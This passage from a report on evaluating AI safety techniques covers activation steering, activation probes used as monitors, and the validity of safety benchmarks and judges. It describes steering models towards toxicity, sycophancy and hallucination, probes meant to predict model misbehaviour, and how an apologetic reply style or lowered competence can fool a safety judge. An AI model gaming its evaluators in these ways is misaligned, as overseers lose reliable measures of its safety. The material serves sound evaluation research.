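Exchangeability also depends on what the deployer knows. If the deployer knows only that the next setting resembles the ten in the table, −5.8 to 13.8 is a reasonable range for A's effect. Once the deployer learns whether the product takes text or images, only the matching settings are relevant. If it takes audio, the table has no matching settings, and any forecast depends on a judgement about whether A's effect on audio would be closer to its effect on text or on images.

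## Experiments that compare safety techniques across models and concepts

A deployer can put more trust in a forecast for an untested setting if a technique's effect usually varies little between settings. Experiments that run the same techniques on several models and concepts give some idea of how much it varies. A technique may show a *uniform gain*, with about the same benefit everywhere; a *gain of varying size*, which is always positive but much larger in some settings than in others; or a *change of sign*, helping in some settings and doing harm in others. In the constructed example, A's results in the eight language settings are consistent with a uniform gain, but the full table shows a change of sign.

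### How recursive feature machines find a concept

MIT News credited one method with finding and steering more than 500 concepts, one of the widest claims in this field. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) first described the method and includes detailed comparisons of ways to detect harmful or false text. *Science* published a later version, *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, in February 2026.

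The method starts with example prompts that researchers have labelled as containing a concept or not. The model reads each prompt, and the researchers record its activations at the last token (a token is a word or part of a word). They then train a separate predictor for each layer to tell the two groups apart. The predictor is a recursive feature machine, or RFM, which judges a new activation vector $x$ by its similarity to each labelled example $z$:

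$$K_M(x,z) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{b}\sqrt{(x-z)^\top M (x-z)}\right)$$

The constant $b$ sets how fast similarity fades with distance. The matrix $M$ sets how much each direction in the activations counts towards that distance. At first all directions count equally. After training the predictor $f$, the RFM measures how its output responds to small changes in the activations of each of the $n$ examples, and updates the matrix:

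$$M_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top$$

The RFM then trains a new predictor with the new matrix, which gives more weight to directions that strongly affect the prediction. After several rounds, the researchers take the main directions of $M$ (its top eigenvectors) as the concept's directions in that layer. For example, if only the first of two coordinates affected the prediction, the top eigenvector would point along that coordinate.

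The researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of the top direction to its activations at each layer, as is standard. To detect the concept, they measure how far a prompt's activations extend along each direction, then train a final predictor on the measurements from all the layers, a step they call aggregation.

A win at detection is weak evidence about steering, because the two tasks may need different directions. Beaglehole and colleagues point out that the direction that best separates English from Chinese text may not be the one that turns an English answer into a Chinese one, and they call the link between detection and steering an open question.

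### Thirteen comparisons and five winners

The first version tested detection with three language models: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-2-9B (the last number is the size in billions of parameters). The test data covered hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), harmful requests, toxic chat and untruthful answers. Beaglehole and colleagues tried an RFM on the best single layer and five ways of aggregating layers. They compared these six variants with ordinary linear and logistic regression on the best single layer and with two published detectors, LAT and LLM-Check.

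Their main measure was F1, which is high only if a detector finds most of the harmful items and raises few false alarms. The table below gives F1 differences in points on a scale of 0 to 100, calculated from the scores in the first version. Where a variant has an arrow, the predictor before the arrow works on each layer and the one after it combines the layers. Both columns of leads are relative to the best earlier method in that row.

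| Data | Model | Best new variant | Its lead | Lead of RFM → linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (hallucination) | Llama 8B | RFM → RFM | +1.2 | +1.1 |
| HaluEval, general | Llama 8B | RFM → linear | +9.2 | +9.2 |
| FAVA (hallucination) | Llama 8B | RFM → RFM or linear | +4.4 | +4.4 |
| HaluEval-Wild | Llama 8B | RFM, single layer | +1.6 | −3.9 |
| AgentHarm (harmful requests) | Llama 8B | RFM → linear | +3.2 | +3.2 |
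| | Llama 70B | RFM, single layer | +11.9 | +11.6 |
| | Gemma 9B | RFM → linear | +5.2 | +5.2 |
| ToxicChat | Llama 8B | linear → RFM | +8.1 | −0.3 |
| | Llama 70B | linear → linear | +2.0 | −0.1 |
| | Gemma 9B | linear → linear | +3.4 | +2.9 |
| TruthGen (untruthful answers) | Llama 8B | RFM → linear | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| | Llama 70B | RFM, single layer | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| | Gemma 9B | RFM → linear | +1.7 | +1.7 |

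In every row, one of the new variants wins, by 4.0 points on average, but no single variant wins every row. The nine rows on harmful, toxic and untruthful text alone have four different winners, and in two of those rows the winning variant doesn't use an RFM.

The last column shows the results if a user has to pick one variant and keep it. RFM → linear wins nine of the thirteen rows, with an average lead of 2.7 points. Even that lead overstates what a user could expect, because nobody would have known beforehand that RFM → linear wins most often. Using RFM at both stages wins eight rows and leads by 1.6 points on average, but trails by 9.4 points on AgentHarm with the smaller Llama model.

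The comparison also disadvantages the new method in one way, because the earlier method it is compared with changes from row to row. When the earlier method is always single-layer linear regression, RFM → linear still wins nine rows, and its average lead rises to 3.8 points. Three of its four losses are by 0.3 points or less. The fourth is on HaluEval-Wild, where each test set has 50 items. One item is therefore worth two points of accuracy, which is more than the winner's 1.6-point lead over the best earlier method there.

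Beaglehole and colleagues give margins of error for the four hallucination rows. On FAVA and HaluEval-Wild, the best new variant's lead is within those margins. On the other two datasets, the lead over earlier methods is clear, but the top two variants are only 0.1 points apart, so their order could easily be due to chance. RFM → linear thus shows a gain that ranges from almost nothing on untruthful answers to more than 11 points on harmful requests, but the data don't establish that the sign ever changes.

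The choice of metric and model also affects the headline result. Beaglehole and colleagues write that aggregation with an RFM outperformed GPT-4o, a much larger model that they asked to judge the text. On FAVA, it did so on accuracy (68.4% against 66.9%) but not on F1 (65.2 against 66.0). They also report that an RFM was part of the best detector on every hallucination dataset. For Gemma-2-9B, however, an earlier method did best on one of the four datasets. The claim holds because they took the best result across both models, which came from Llama-3.1-8B on all four datasets.

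### Some variant or one fixed method

A deployer can choose a method if one fixed method wins in every setting, but not if the wins are split among variants. Suppose, in the constructed example, that A's developers also offer a variant, A2, that does 1 point worse than the baseline in every language setting and 3 points better in both vision-language settings. Some version of A now wins all ten settings, but A alone still wins only eight, and A2 alone wins two and has an average effect of −0.2 points.

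The pair is useful in this case because software can check whether a request contains an image. A system that used A for text and A2 for images would gain 5.4 points on average. The detection results give users no similar way to know in advance that linear regression on each layer works best for toxic chat and an RFM works best for harmful requests. A user with labelled examples from the new setting could try all the variants on some of them and keep the best. That procedure would then be the technique, and the number to report would be its performance on fresh examples.

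Testing many variants also makes it more likely that one of them comes first by chance. If six new variants and four earlier methods were all equally good, with independent errors, a new variant would come first in 60% of rows on average, or 67% with only three earlier methods. A new variant came first in all thirteen rows, which is more than this effect would explain, so some part of the new approach probably does help. It is less clear which part helps, or whether it would help in a setting outside these thirteen.

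Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, report both kinds of claim for the same experiment. Developers need examples of bad answers to train safety classifiers, but well-trained models rarely produce them. The researchers therefore steered two models, OLMo-2-7B and OLMo-2-32B, towards four faults: toxicity, hallucination, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and unfaithfulness to a source text. They used four methods, including RFM, to extract steering directions, and trained classifiers on the steered answers. For comparison, they trained a classifier on answers obtained by prompting a model to misbehave.

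With its best configuration, steering produced a better classifier than prompting for three of the four concepts. But only 41 of the 136 steering configurations tested (30%) beat prompting, so someone who picked a configuration at random would usually have been better off with a prompt.

Steering strength explains much of this. Stronger steering made the fault more common in the answers, but it also made them less coherent and more alike, and a classifier learns little from a thousand copies of one bad answer. In the example that Deshpande and colleagues plot, unfaithful answers from the smaller model, the best classifier came from moderate strength. To find good configurations without training a classifier each time, they combine three scores for success, coherence and diversity:

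$$H = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{s}+\dfrac{1}{c}+\dfrac{1}{v}}$$

$H$ is the harmonic mean, which any single low score pulls down sharply. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a harmonic mean of 0.25. $H$ tracked classifier performance more consistently across concepts than success and coherence alone did. But the researchers first rescale each score so that the worst configuration gets 0 and the best gets 1, so $H$ violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, as other rescaled averages do.

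### How one token reverses a ranking

The published version of the RFM work has a broader steering test. According to MIT News, the researchers looked for 512 concepts in five classes: fears, moods, fondness for a place, expert roles and personas such as Ada Lovelace. They trained the RFM on 100 prompts related to a concept and 100 unrelated ones. In *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, Patringenaru (2026) adds that the models included Llama and DeepSeek and that steering worked in English, Chinese and Hindi. In one example from MIT News, the researchers steered a vision-language model into explaining a famous photograph of Earth as a conspiracy theorist would. They could not test closed commercial models such as Claude.

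Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, one of the *Science* paper's researchers, also worked on a follow-up, *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026). The researchers tested the same 512 concepts on Llama-3.1-8B with the same scoring procedure, changing only the token at which they read the activations.

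Every prompt to this model ends with the same four tokens, which mark the start of its response: a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a line break. The *Science* paper used the closing marker. The table gives the percentage of concepts in each class that the researchers could steer the model towards. It omits the word "assistant" and the line break because neither had the highest percentage in any class.

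| | Opening marker | Closing marker | Opening minus closing | Chosen by attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 74.5 | 10.3 | +64.2 | 72.7 |
| Places | 76.7 | 20.0 | +56.7 | 77.9 |
| Personas | 46.4 | 62.5 | −16.1 | 62.7 |
| Experts | 36.3 | 54.7 | −18.4 | 78.6 |
| Moods | 72.5 | 99.0 | −26.5 | 99.0 |
| Average | 61.3 | 49.3 | +12.0 | 78.2 |

The opening marker beats the closing marker by 64.2 points on fears and loses to it by 26.5 on moods. Each class has roughly 100 concepts, so chance can't explain gaps of that size. The closing marker wins three of the five classes, but the opening marker's average is 12 points higher, so the two ways of combining the results disagree. Neither summary is much use for forecasting a sixth class, because the five differences have a standard deviation of about 45 points and a random-effects prediction interval would cover every possible result.

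A researcher who tested only moods would have concluded that the closing marker steers almost perfectly, while one who tested only fears would have concluded that the model has hardly any usable representation of them. Davarmanesh and colleagues found that results depended on the token in a similar way when they replaced the RFM with four other methods of extracting a direction, so the problem is not specific to RFMs.

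To solve this, the researchers let the choice of token vary. They extract a concept by adding an instruction to half of their prompts, such as to play someone who is afraid of marriage. *Attention* is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it processes a later one. At each layer, the researchers read the activations from whichever of the four final tokens attends most to the added instruction. In four of the five classes, this method comes within two points of the best fixed token or slightly beats it, and for experts it is 24 points better.

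Davarmanesh and colleagues then changed the training labels. An instruction to act afraid of snakes should affect the answer to "What is your greatest fear?" more than the answer to "What color is the sky?", but the usual method gives both prompts the same label. They instead labelled each prompt by the amount of attention from the chosen token to the instruction. With both changes, the share of concepts they could steer rose to about 95%.

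The 49% and 95% results used the same model, concepts and scoring procedure, so the improvement comes from the technique and not from an easier test. A reader of the earlier result could easily have mistaken a poor choice of token for a limit of the model, or of steering in general. The technique may score somewhat below 95% on new concepts, because the researchers compared their design choices on the same 512 concepts. The new labels did also help on a larger Llama model and on Qwen models.

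### Sparse autoencoders and single neurons

Sparse autoencoders raise the same question of whether a technique is weak or only badly set up. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. It learns without labels, and people or other models work out afterwards what each direction seems to represent. Anthropic used this approach to make Claude talk constantly about the Golden Gate Bridge.

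*The Eiffel Tower Llama* describes an attempt to repeat that demonstration with an open model and a different landmark. It reports that, despite the original demonstration, a 2025 comparison called AxBench found sparse autoencoders to be among the least effective ways to steer. A result like that may arise because the dictionary lacks a direction for the concept. The experimenters may also have picked the wrong direction because its label looked right, or added too much or too little of the right one, and neither of these is a fault of the dictionary. To tell these causes apart, an experimenter has to keep the dictionary, prompts and judge fixed while changing how features are chosen or how strongly they are applied.

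A neuron in a language model adds a fixed vector to the activations whenever it fires, so a researcher can steer with that vector without training anything. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by looking at which passages made them fire and what they contributed to the model's output. In some cases, a Claude agent chose them. These neurons steered the models' behaviour about as well as trained methods, which suggests that careful selection can make up for the lack of training.

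They did less well at detection, where they generally found harmful text better than a keyword search did but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Whether training is worthwhile therefore depends on the task, and averaging steering and detection scores would hide this.

An outside test of RFM detection shows how easily the technique and the test can change together. Hazenoot (2026), in *Measuring ESG Content in Financial Text with Frozen LLM Activations*, a bachelor's thesis, used activations to find sentences about environmental, social and governance matters in company reports and news. Hazenoot expected RFM to be the strongest of the activation-based methods, but linear probes came first on all three topics:

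| | Best linear probe (% correct) | Best RFM (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| Social | 92.4 | 88.6 |
| Governance | 87.6 | 86.6 |

The gap between RFM and the best linear probe is larger when both use the same model. With Llama-3.1-8B on the environmental sentences, RFM got 90.2% right and the best linear probe got 94.7%.

This reverses the order in *Aggregate and conquer*, where RFM variants mostly beat linear ones, but only for the two procedures as tested. It doesn't show that linear directions are better than RFM directions on financial text, because the procedures differed in other ways. Hazenoot averaged the RFM's similarity scores over the layers and applied a threshold, whereas the linear probes fed a second predictor that learned how much weight to give each layer. Beaglehole and colleagues gave their RFMs such a predictor too. Hazenoot's linear probes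 also had about 1,600 training sentences in each round, compared with 1,000 for the RFM, and the RFM was scored only once, on 500 held-out sentences.

The first version of the RFM paper contains a milder example of this. When Beaglehole and colleagues steered models to translate Python programs into JavaScript, RFM got the best ratings overall, while principal component analysis, a common method, produced no valid translations. The choice of method made little difference when they steered towards Mandarin, German or Spanish, where all five methods succeeded with similar ratings.

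### Where steering fails or reverses

*SteeringControl* (2025) compared five popular steering methods on Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Strong performance depended on the combination of method, model and behaviour. Poor combinations could also cause severe *entanglement*, in which steering one behaviour unintentionally changes others.

Averages for a technique, a model or a concept can't show an interaction, which occurs when a technique's effect depends on the model or concept. Suppose that method X gains 10 points on Qwen and nothing on Llama, while method Y gains 10 points on Llama and nothing on Qwen. Both methods then average 5 points, and so do both models, so the choice of method appears not to matter. A deployer can find the interaction only by looking at the result for the intended combination, or by testing that combination if the result is missing.

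The effect can also vary within a cell. Deshpande and colleagues cite earlier research in which many concepts could not be steered at all. Even for concepts that could be, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on a substantial share of prompts. If steering makes the answers to 30 of 200 prompts safer and the answers to 10 others more dangerous, the table shows only a net gain of 10 percentage points. The 10 more dangerous answers matter for a safety technique, particularly if an attacker can work out what those prompts have in common.

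Researchers disagree about whether steering gets easier or harder as models grow. Patringenaru quotes the *Science* paper's observation that "newer and larger LLMs were more steerable." But Deshpande and colleagues got consistently better results on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model than on the 32-billion-parameter one. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a forum post, describes a small experiment in steering models to give false answers to factual questions. This was easy with the smaller models, but the larger ones became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer.

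These results may not conflict, because the tasks differ. A larger model may be better at playing a medievalist and also harder to steer away from a fact it has learned. The choice of layers may matter too. Davarmanesh and colleagues found that steering every layer worked best in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but that steering about half the layers worked nearly as well in the 70-billion-parameter one. Whatever the reason, a deployer extending a result from small open models to a large one can't simply correct for model size, because whether to adjust the result up or down depends on what the steering is for.

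Steering strength is another part of the setting that results tables often leave out. Changing it can change which task a direction steers towards. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) built a single direction that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. Adding directions can also have unexpected effects. Beaglehole and colleagues had earlier combined concepts by adding their directions, for instance to get dishonest answers in Shakespearean English, but Hewitt trained two directions that each steer well for one task and, when added together, steer for an unrelated third.

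Hewitt trained these directions to behave strangely, which proves that such behaviour is possible but doesn't show how common it is. Ordinary directions may behave much more predictably. Still, a developer who has tested a technique at strengths of 2 and 4 can't assume it is safe at 3, and two steering methods that each passed their tests may fail when a product uses both.

Spotting failures early would help if they are hard to avoid. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* describes 1.4 million steered answers covering 150 concepts, with each answer labelled as a success or a failure. The aim is to find out whether a model's internal state after the first few tokens predicts whether steering will work. A reliable predictor could turn a mix of gains and losses into a smaller but safer gain, since a system could stop steering when failure looks likely. In the constructed example, a system that correctly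 detected A's losses and used the baseline there would gain 4.8 points on average and never do worse than the baseline. The predictor would also need testing in new settings, because it might work only on concepts like the 150 it learned from.

### Probes outside their training data

Probes have a similar problem on text unlike their training examples, although their results vary more than those for steering. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* reports the most encouraging results, from probes trained on synthetic conversations to detect high-stakes ones and tested on varied real-world data. Their mean AUROC was above 0.91. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probes did about as well as medium-sized language models used as monitors, with roughly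 a millionth of the computation.

When a monitoring technique uses less compute than the one it is compared with, equal performance is a win, because the technique can check every conversation and pass the doubtful ones to a monitor that uses more compute.

Predicting what a model is about to do seems much harder. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* tests whether probes can predict misbehaviour. In a Llama model, probes could identify which domain a prompt came from almost perfectly, with an AUC (the same measure) of 0.999. The best probe for future behaviour reached 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points above that of always guessing the more common outcome. Probes trained in one domain and used in another gave no improvement in five of the six possible pairings.

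A probe may do well in one setting and fail in the next, as in those figures, because it relies on a shortcut. If models misbehave more often in one kind of scenario, a probe can score well by recognizing the scenario, without detecting anything about the model's decision. The shortcut stops working when the scenario changes. A probe for high stakes has less need of a shortcut, because the stakes are a property of the conversation, which the model has already read. This may be why the two studies' results differed so much.

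Researchers can look for such a shortcut by including safe and unsafe behaviour in the same scenario and by holding back whole domains for the final test. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* also recommends checking that the result is specific to the concept. In its tests on Gemma, the case for the emotion directions weakened when the researchers compared the steering effects of those directions with the effects of directions for cats, weather, sports and geography.

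*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports the same difficulty with hallucination detectors. How well a detector generalizes can depend heavily on its type. Beaglehole and colleagues learned directions from question answering and used them to detect hallucinations in HaluEval's general task. On question answering itself, single-layer logistic regression had an F1 of 92.7, close to the 93.8 of RFM → linear. On the general task, its F1 fell to 24.4, while RFM → linear still reached 72.1. The question-answering results alone would have given little reason to prefer one over the other.

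## Whether safety benchmarks measure the same thing

Averages, win rates and prediction intervals across settings are meaningful only if the settings measure the same quantity. In the constructed example, "harmful" would have to mean the same thing for all ten results. In practice, one test may count any reply that raises an ethical concern as harmful, while another counts only replies that contain working instructions. A technique could then win on one test and lose on the other without behaving any differently. Putting both tests on a scale from 0 to 100 makes their scores look comparable but doesn't change what each test measures.

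### Construct validity

Psychologists have long had the same difficulty with properties such as intelligence and extraversion, which nobody can observe directly. They call such a property a *construct*. A test has *construct validity* to the extent that its scores are evidence about the construct it is supposed to measure. For example, a questionnaire about extraversion needs to give high scores to people who behave in an extraverted way.

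*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) examines how AI researchers deal with construct validity. For the study, 29 experts reviewed 445 papers, drawn from six leading conferences, that introduced benchmarks for language models. Of these papers, 78% defined what they were measuring, but 48% of the definitions were contested, as definitions of "harmlessness" tend to be. Only 53% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These figures are only a rough guide to safety benchmarks, since just 8% of the papers concerned alignment and reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately.

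In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed checking validity by comparing many tests. Tests of the same construct should rank people, or models, in similar orders. They should also agree with each other more than they agree with tests of other constructs that use the same method. That requirement matters because a shared method can produce agreement by itself. Suppose the measured effect in every setting contains the same error $b$:

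$$y_i = \theta_i + b + \varepsilon_i$$

Adding settings averages out the random errors $\varepsilon_i$ but does not reduce $b$, the error they all share. Ten thermometers from the same faulty batch can agree perfectly and all read two degrees high. Statistical dependence among settings widens the interval around an average, but $b$ shifts the whole interval, and no calculation on the results alone can detect it.

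One possible source of such an error is the questionnaire format of many safety tests, which describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. TrustLLM, for instance, tells the model that it is a babysitter and asks whether it would keep the child safe or expose the child to something lethal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that the answers are unlikely to predict what an agent built on the same model would do. An agent works through long streams of emails, files and messages, can choose among many actions, and often has to notice for itself that something is wrong. They acknowledge that the evidence is preliminary, but if they are right, ten questionnaires would all mislead in the same way.

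Many safety benchmarks also have the same gaps. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 81% test only known risks that the developers specified in advance. A technique that wins on twenty such benchmarks may still be untested against an unfamiliar kind of attack. The review also found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass rates, which ignore how serious each failure is.

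### Swapping prompts and judges

A safety benchmark consists mainly of a set of prompts and a scorer that decides whether each reply is safe. The scorer is usually a language model, called the judge, with instructions about what to count as unsafe. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tests all 25 combinations of the prompt sets and scorers from five benchmarks. All five base their categories of harm on the usage policies of major AI companies, which might be a reason to expect them to agree.

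They tested 13 open models: four standard ones, three altered to remove their tendency to refuse, and six that other developers had trained further, for example on finance or medicine. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers rated that same answer. The table shows how many replies to the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark each scorer labeled unsafe.

| Scorer | Judge model | What it looks for | Replies called unsafe |
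|---|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | ChatGLM2-6B | Any kind of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | GPT-4o-mini | A specific and convincing answer, not a refusal | about 45% |
| HarmEval | GPT-4o-mini | Ethical concerns | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | GPT-4o-mini | Compliance that violates policy | about 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Llama-3-70B | Specific harmful details | about 12% |

Khan and Hadfield-Menell left the ForbiddenQuestions scorer out of comparisons between models because it labels nearly everything unsafe. Changing the scorer typically moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did. The median standard deviation was 15.5 percentage points across scorers and 9.9 across prompts. Scorers had the larger effect for 8 of the 13 models, but Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison only suggestive because their sample is small. They also can't tell whether the judge model,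 its instructions or its threshold matters most, because they always changed all three together.

A strict scorer doesn't distort a comparison if it is equally strict with every model. The ranking of the models held up at the extremes, where the safest model stayed in the top three in every combination. But one finance model moved across nine of the thirteen places, and two others moved across six. The ranking of two techniques with similar results may be just as sensitive to the choice of scorer.

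The benchmarks' rankings of the models matched much more closely for some harms than for others. In the next table, a rank correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Kind of harm | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Fraud and deception | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Economic harm | 0.81 | 0.81 |
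| Physical harm | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Malware | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Illegal activity | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Financial advice | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

Campbell and Fiske's standard requires the left-hand figure to be higher than the right-hand one. It is for the first four harms, but by at most 0.03, which means little with 13 models. The high correlations in both columns may mostly reflect how willing each model is to answer at all, especially as the panel included models that rarely refuse. The last three rows give a clearer result. For example, scorers disagreed about whether a reply that explains how a data breach exposes private information is harmful or just informative.

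On Qwen3-8B, CAM-Steer's higher average than AdaSteer's depends on its large leads on hate and privacy, two of the three areas in which the choice of benchmark most affects how models rank. Another benchmark's privacy prompts might give a smaller lead or none, although Khan and Hadfield-Menell ranked models rather than steering methods.

Question format can also affect scores. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave models the same test items with and without multiple-choice options. Without the options, models scored 4.8 points higher on a bias benchmark and 19.6 points higher on a test of sycophancy. Gringras scored the open answers with a language model and the multiple-choice answers by extracting the chosen letter, so the gaps reflect the whole procedure and not just the wording. He also found that identifying refusals by keywords instead of with a judge would have created,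 reversed or exaggerated four of his five exploratory findings. He estimated how reliably a combined score from four benchmarks ranks models at 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.879, so the combined score could be anything from useless to very good.

### Safety scores that follow capability

A safety benchmark may also measure general capability rather than safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) calculated a general capability score for each of several dozen models from tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, then checked how closely the ranking on each safety benchmark followed it. Around half of the safety benchmarks followed it closely. The correlation was 0.82 for ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A company could therefore train a larger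 model and advertise its higher scores on these benchmarks as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. Resistance to jailbreaks did not follow capability in this way, and more capable models were more sycophantic.

A later paper, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), supports the concern but shows a more complicated pattern. It ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often agreed only weakly. Rankings on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability rankings than to one another, though privacy and unsafe behaviour were negatively related to capability. Weak agreement doesn't prove that the benchmarks are bad, because a concept such as bias may have several unrelated parts.

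Accuracy on BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, was more closely related to reasoning than to other bias scores. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

The choice of metric can also determine whether a safety score follows capability. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied R-Judge, which asks models to label records of an agent's behaviour as safe or unsafe. Scores on F1, the benchmark's main measure, had a correlation of 0.76 with a general knowledge test. The share of harmless records that models correctly called safe had a correlation of only 0.16. F1 also has a weakness that matters for any comparison of detectors. If a share $\pi$ of the records is unsafe, a program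 that always answers "unsafe" gets

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

On R-Judge, $\pi$ is 0.527, so this program scores 0.69 without reading anything. Five of the 21 real models scored lower.

Researchers usually test a safety technique by comparing the same model with and without it, which removes most of the difference in capability. Some difference can remain because the technique itself can make the model less capable. AgentHarm, another benchmark in Wang, Han and colleagues' study, scores an agent by how much of a harmful task it completes. Steering that makes an agent less competent would improve that score even if the agent attempted harmful tasks just as often. Among 18 models, Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score and the second-lowest score on a hard science exam. The model with the lowest exam score did badly on AgentHarm, so incompetence is at most part of the explanation. Researchers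 can check for this effect by also measuring how well the steered agent completes harmless tasks.

### When a flawed test still picks the better technique

The best defence of imperfect benchmarks is that they can still be used to compare two techniques. If a benchmark is wrong by the same amount for both, the error cancels when we subtract one score from the other. Ren and colleagues give the example of the Brier score, which measures the errors in a model's stated probabilities. Across different models, it mostly tracks accuracy, with a correlation of 0.96, but on a single model we can still use it to tell which of two methods makes the model's confidence more realistic.

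For a judge of harmful replies, the condition is easy to write down. Let $p$ be the true share of harmful replies, $s$ the share of harmful replies that the judge flags, and $f$ the share of harmless replies that it flags by mistake. The measured rate of harm is

$$m = sp + f(1-p)$$

If $s$ and $f$ are the same for both techniques, then

$$m_{\text{baseline}} - m_A = (s-f)\,(p_{\text{baseline}} - p_A)$$

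The judge gets the order right as long as it flags harmful replies more often than harmless ones, and its errors only make the gap look smaller than it is.

Now suppose the judge flags 10% of harmless replies and normally flags 80% of harmful ones, but flags only 50% of harmful replies that begin with "I'm sorry". Of two new techniques, one reduces harm and the other only makes the model start every reply, including the harmful ones, with an apology.

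| | Truly harmful, per 100 replies | Harmful replies caught | Flagged, per 100 replies | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 | 80% | 24 | |
| Useful technique | 14 | 80% | 19.8 | 4.2 |
| Apologetic technique | 20 | 50% | 18 | 6 |

The judge correctly ranks the useful technique above the baseline, but measures only 4.2 points of its true 6-point gain. It ranks the apologetic technique first, even though that technique prevents no harmful replies. The apologetic technique would score worse than the baseline only if it produced more than 35 harmful replies per hundred.

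A's average gain in the eight language settings of the constructed example is also 6 points. If one judge with this weakness had scored all eight, and the baseline produced 20 harmful replies per hundred in each, a technique with no effect could have produced the same results. The meta-analysis would still give a confidence interval of 4.3 to 7.7 and no detectable heterogeneity. A's losses on images might then mean only that a different judge scored those settings.

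*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) found that apologetic wording could bias a language model's safety judgements by up to 15%, and that models differ in how often they apologize. A judge that usually agrees with people can still have this bias, because most collections of human judgements don't control for such wording. Steering a model towards safe replies will probably make it apologize more often, so the technique may change the wording that biases the judge.

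Using more benchmarks helps little if they all rely on similar judges. Desai and colleagues found that whether two benchmarks both used a language model as judge was a better predictor of how similarly they ranked models than whether they tested the same concept. The benchmarks with language-model judges also asked for open-ended answers, so the judges' shared habits may not fully explain the similar rankings.

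A better check is to have people label a sample of replies from each technique separately, which gives separate values of $s$ and $f$. Researchers can then estimate the true rate:

$$p = \frac{m-f}{s-f}$$

For the apologetic technique, this gives $(18-10)/(50-10)$, or 20%, the same as the baseline, so the apparent gain disappears. A single accuracy for the judge, averaged over all the techniques, would hide the difference.

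### The same model behind different interfaces

Even a valid test with a fair judge may examine a different system from the one people use. Researchers usually send prompts through an API, a connection for software, while most people use a chat website that may add hidden instructions, filters and web search. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) compared the two for GPT-5.3 Instant. The study used 401 questions from BBQ and SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge. The team asked each question three times under each of four conditions and collected 4,812 replies.

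| Correct answers (%) | API | Chat website | API with search | Chat website with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 81.9 | 79.1 | 77.8 | 75.9 |
| SafetyBench | 88.5 | 85.9 | 80.6 | 84.4 |

Turning on search lowered the API's SafetyBench score by almost 8 points but raised the website's. Repeating a question could also change the answer. On the website with search, the three replies to a BBQ question were inconsistent 21% of the time. Answers differed somewhat more often between the API and the website than between repeated runs on either one, so chance alone doesn't explain the differences between the two.

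The audit covers one model family in one week, with logged-out users, and can't separate the effects of hidden instructions, filters and other parts of the website. It also didn't test any safety technique. If search lowers the scores of A and the baseline equally, A keeps its lead. But a technique tuned on short prompts through an API may have a different effect when the model reads web pages, and a developer can find out only by testing with search on.

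### How benchmark developers see their own work

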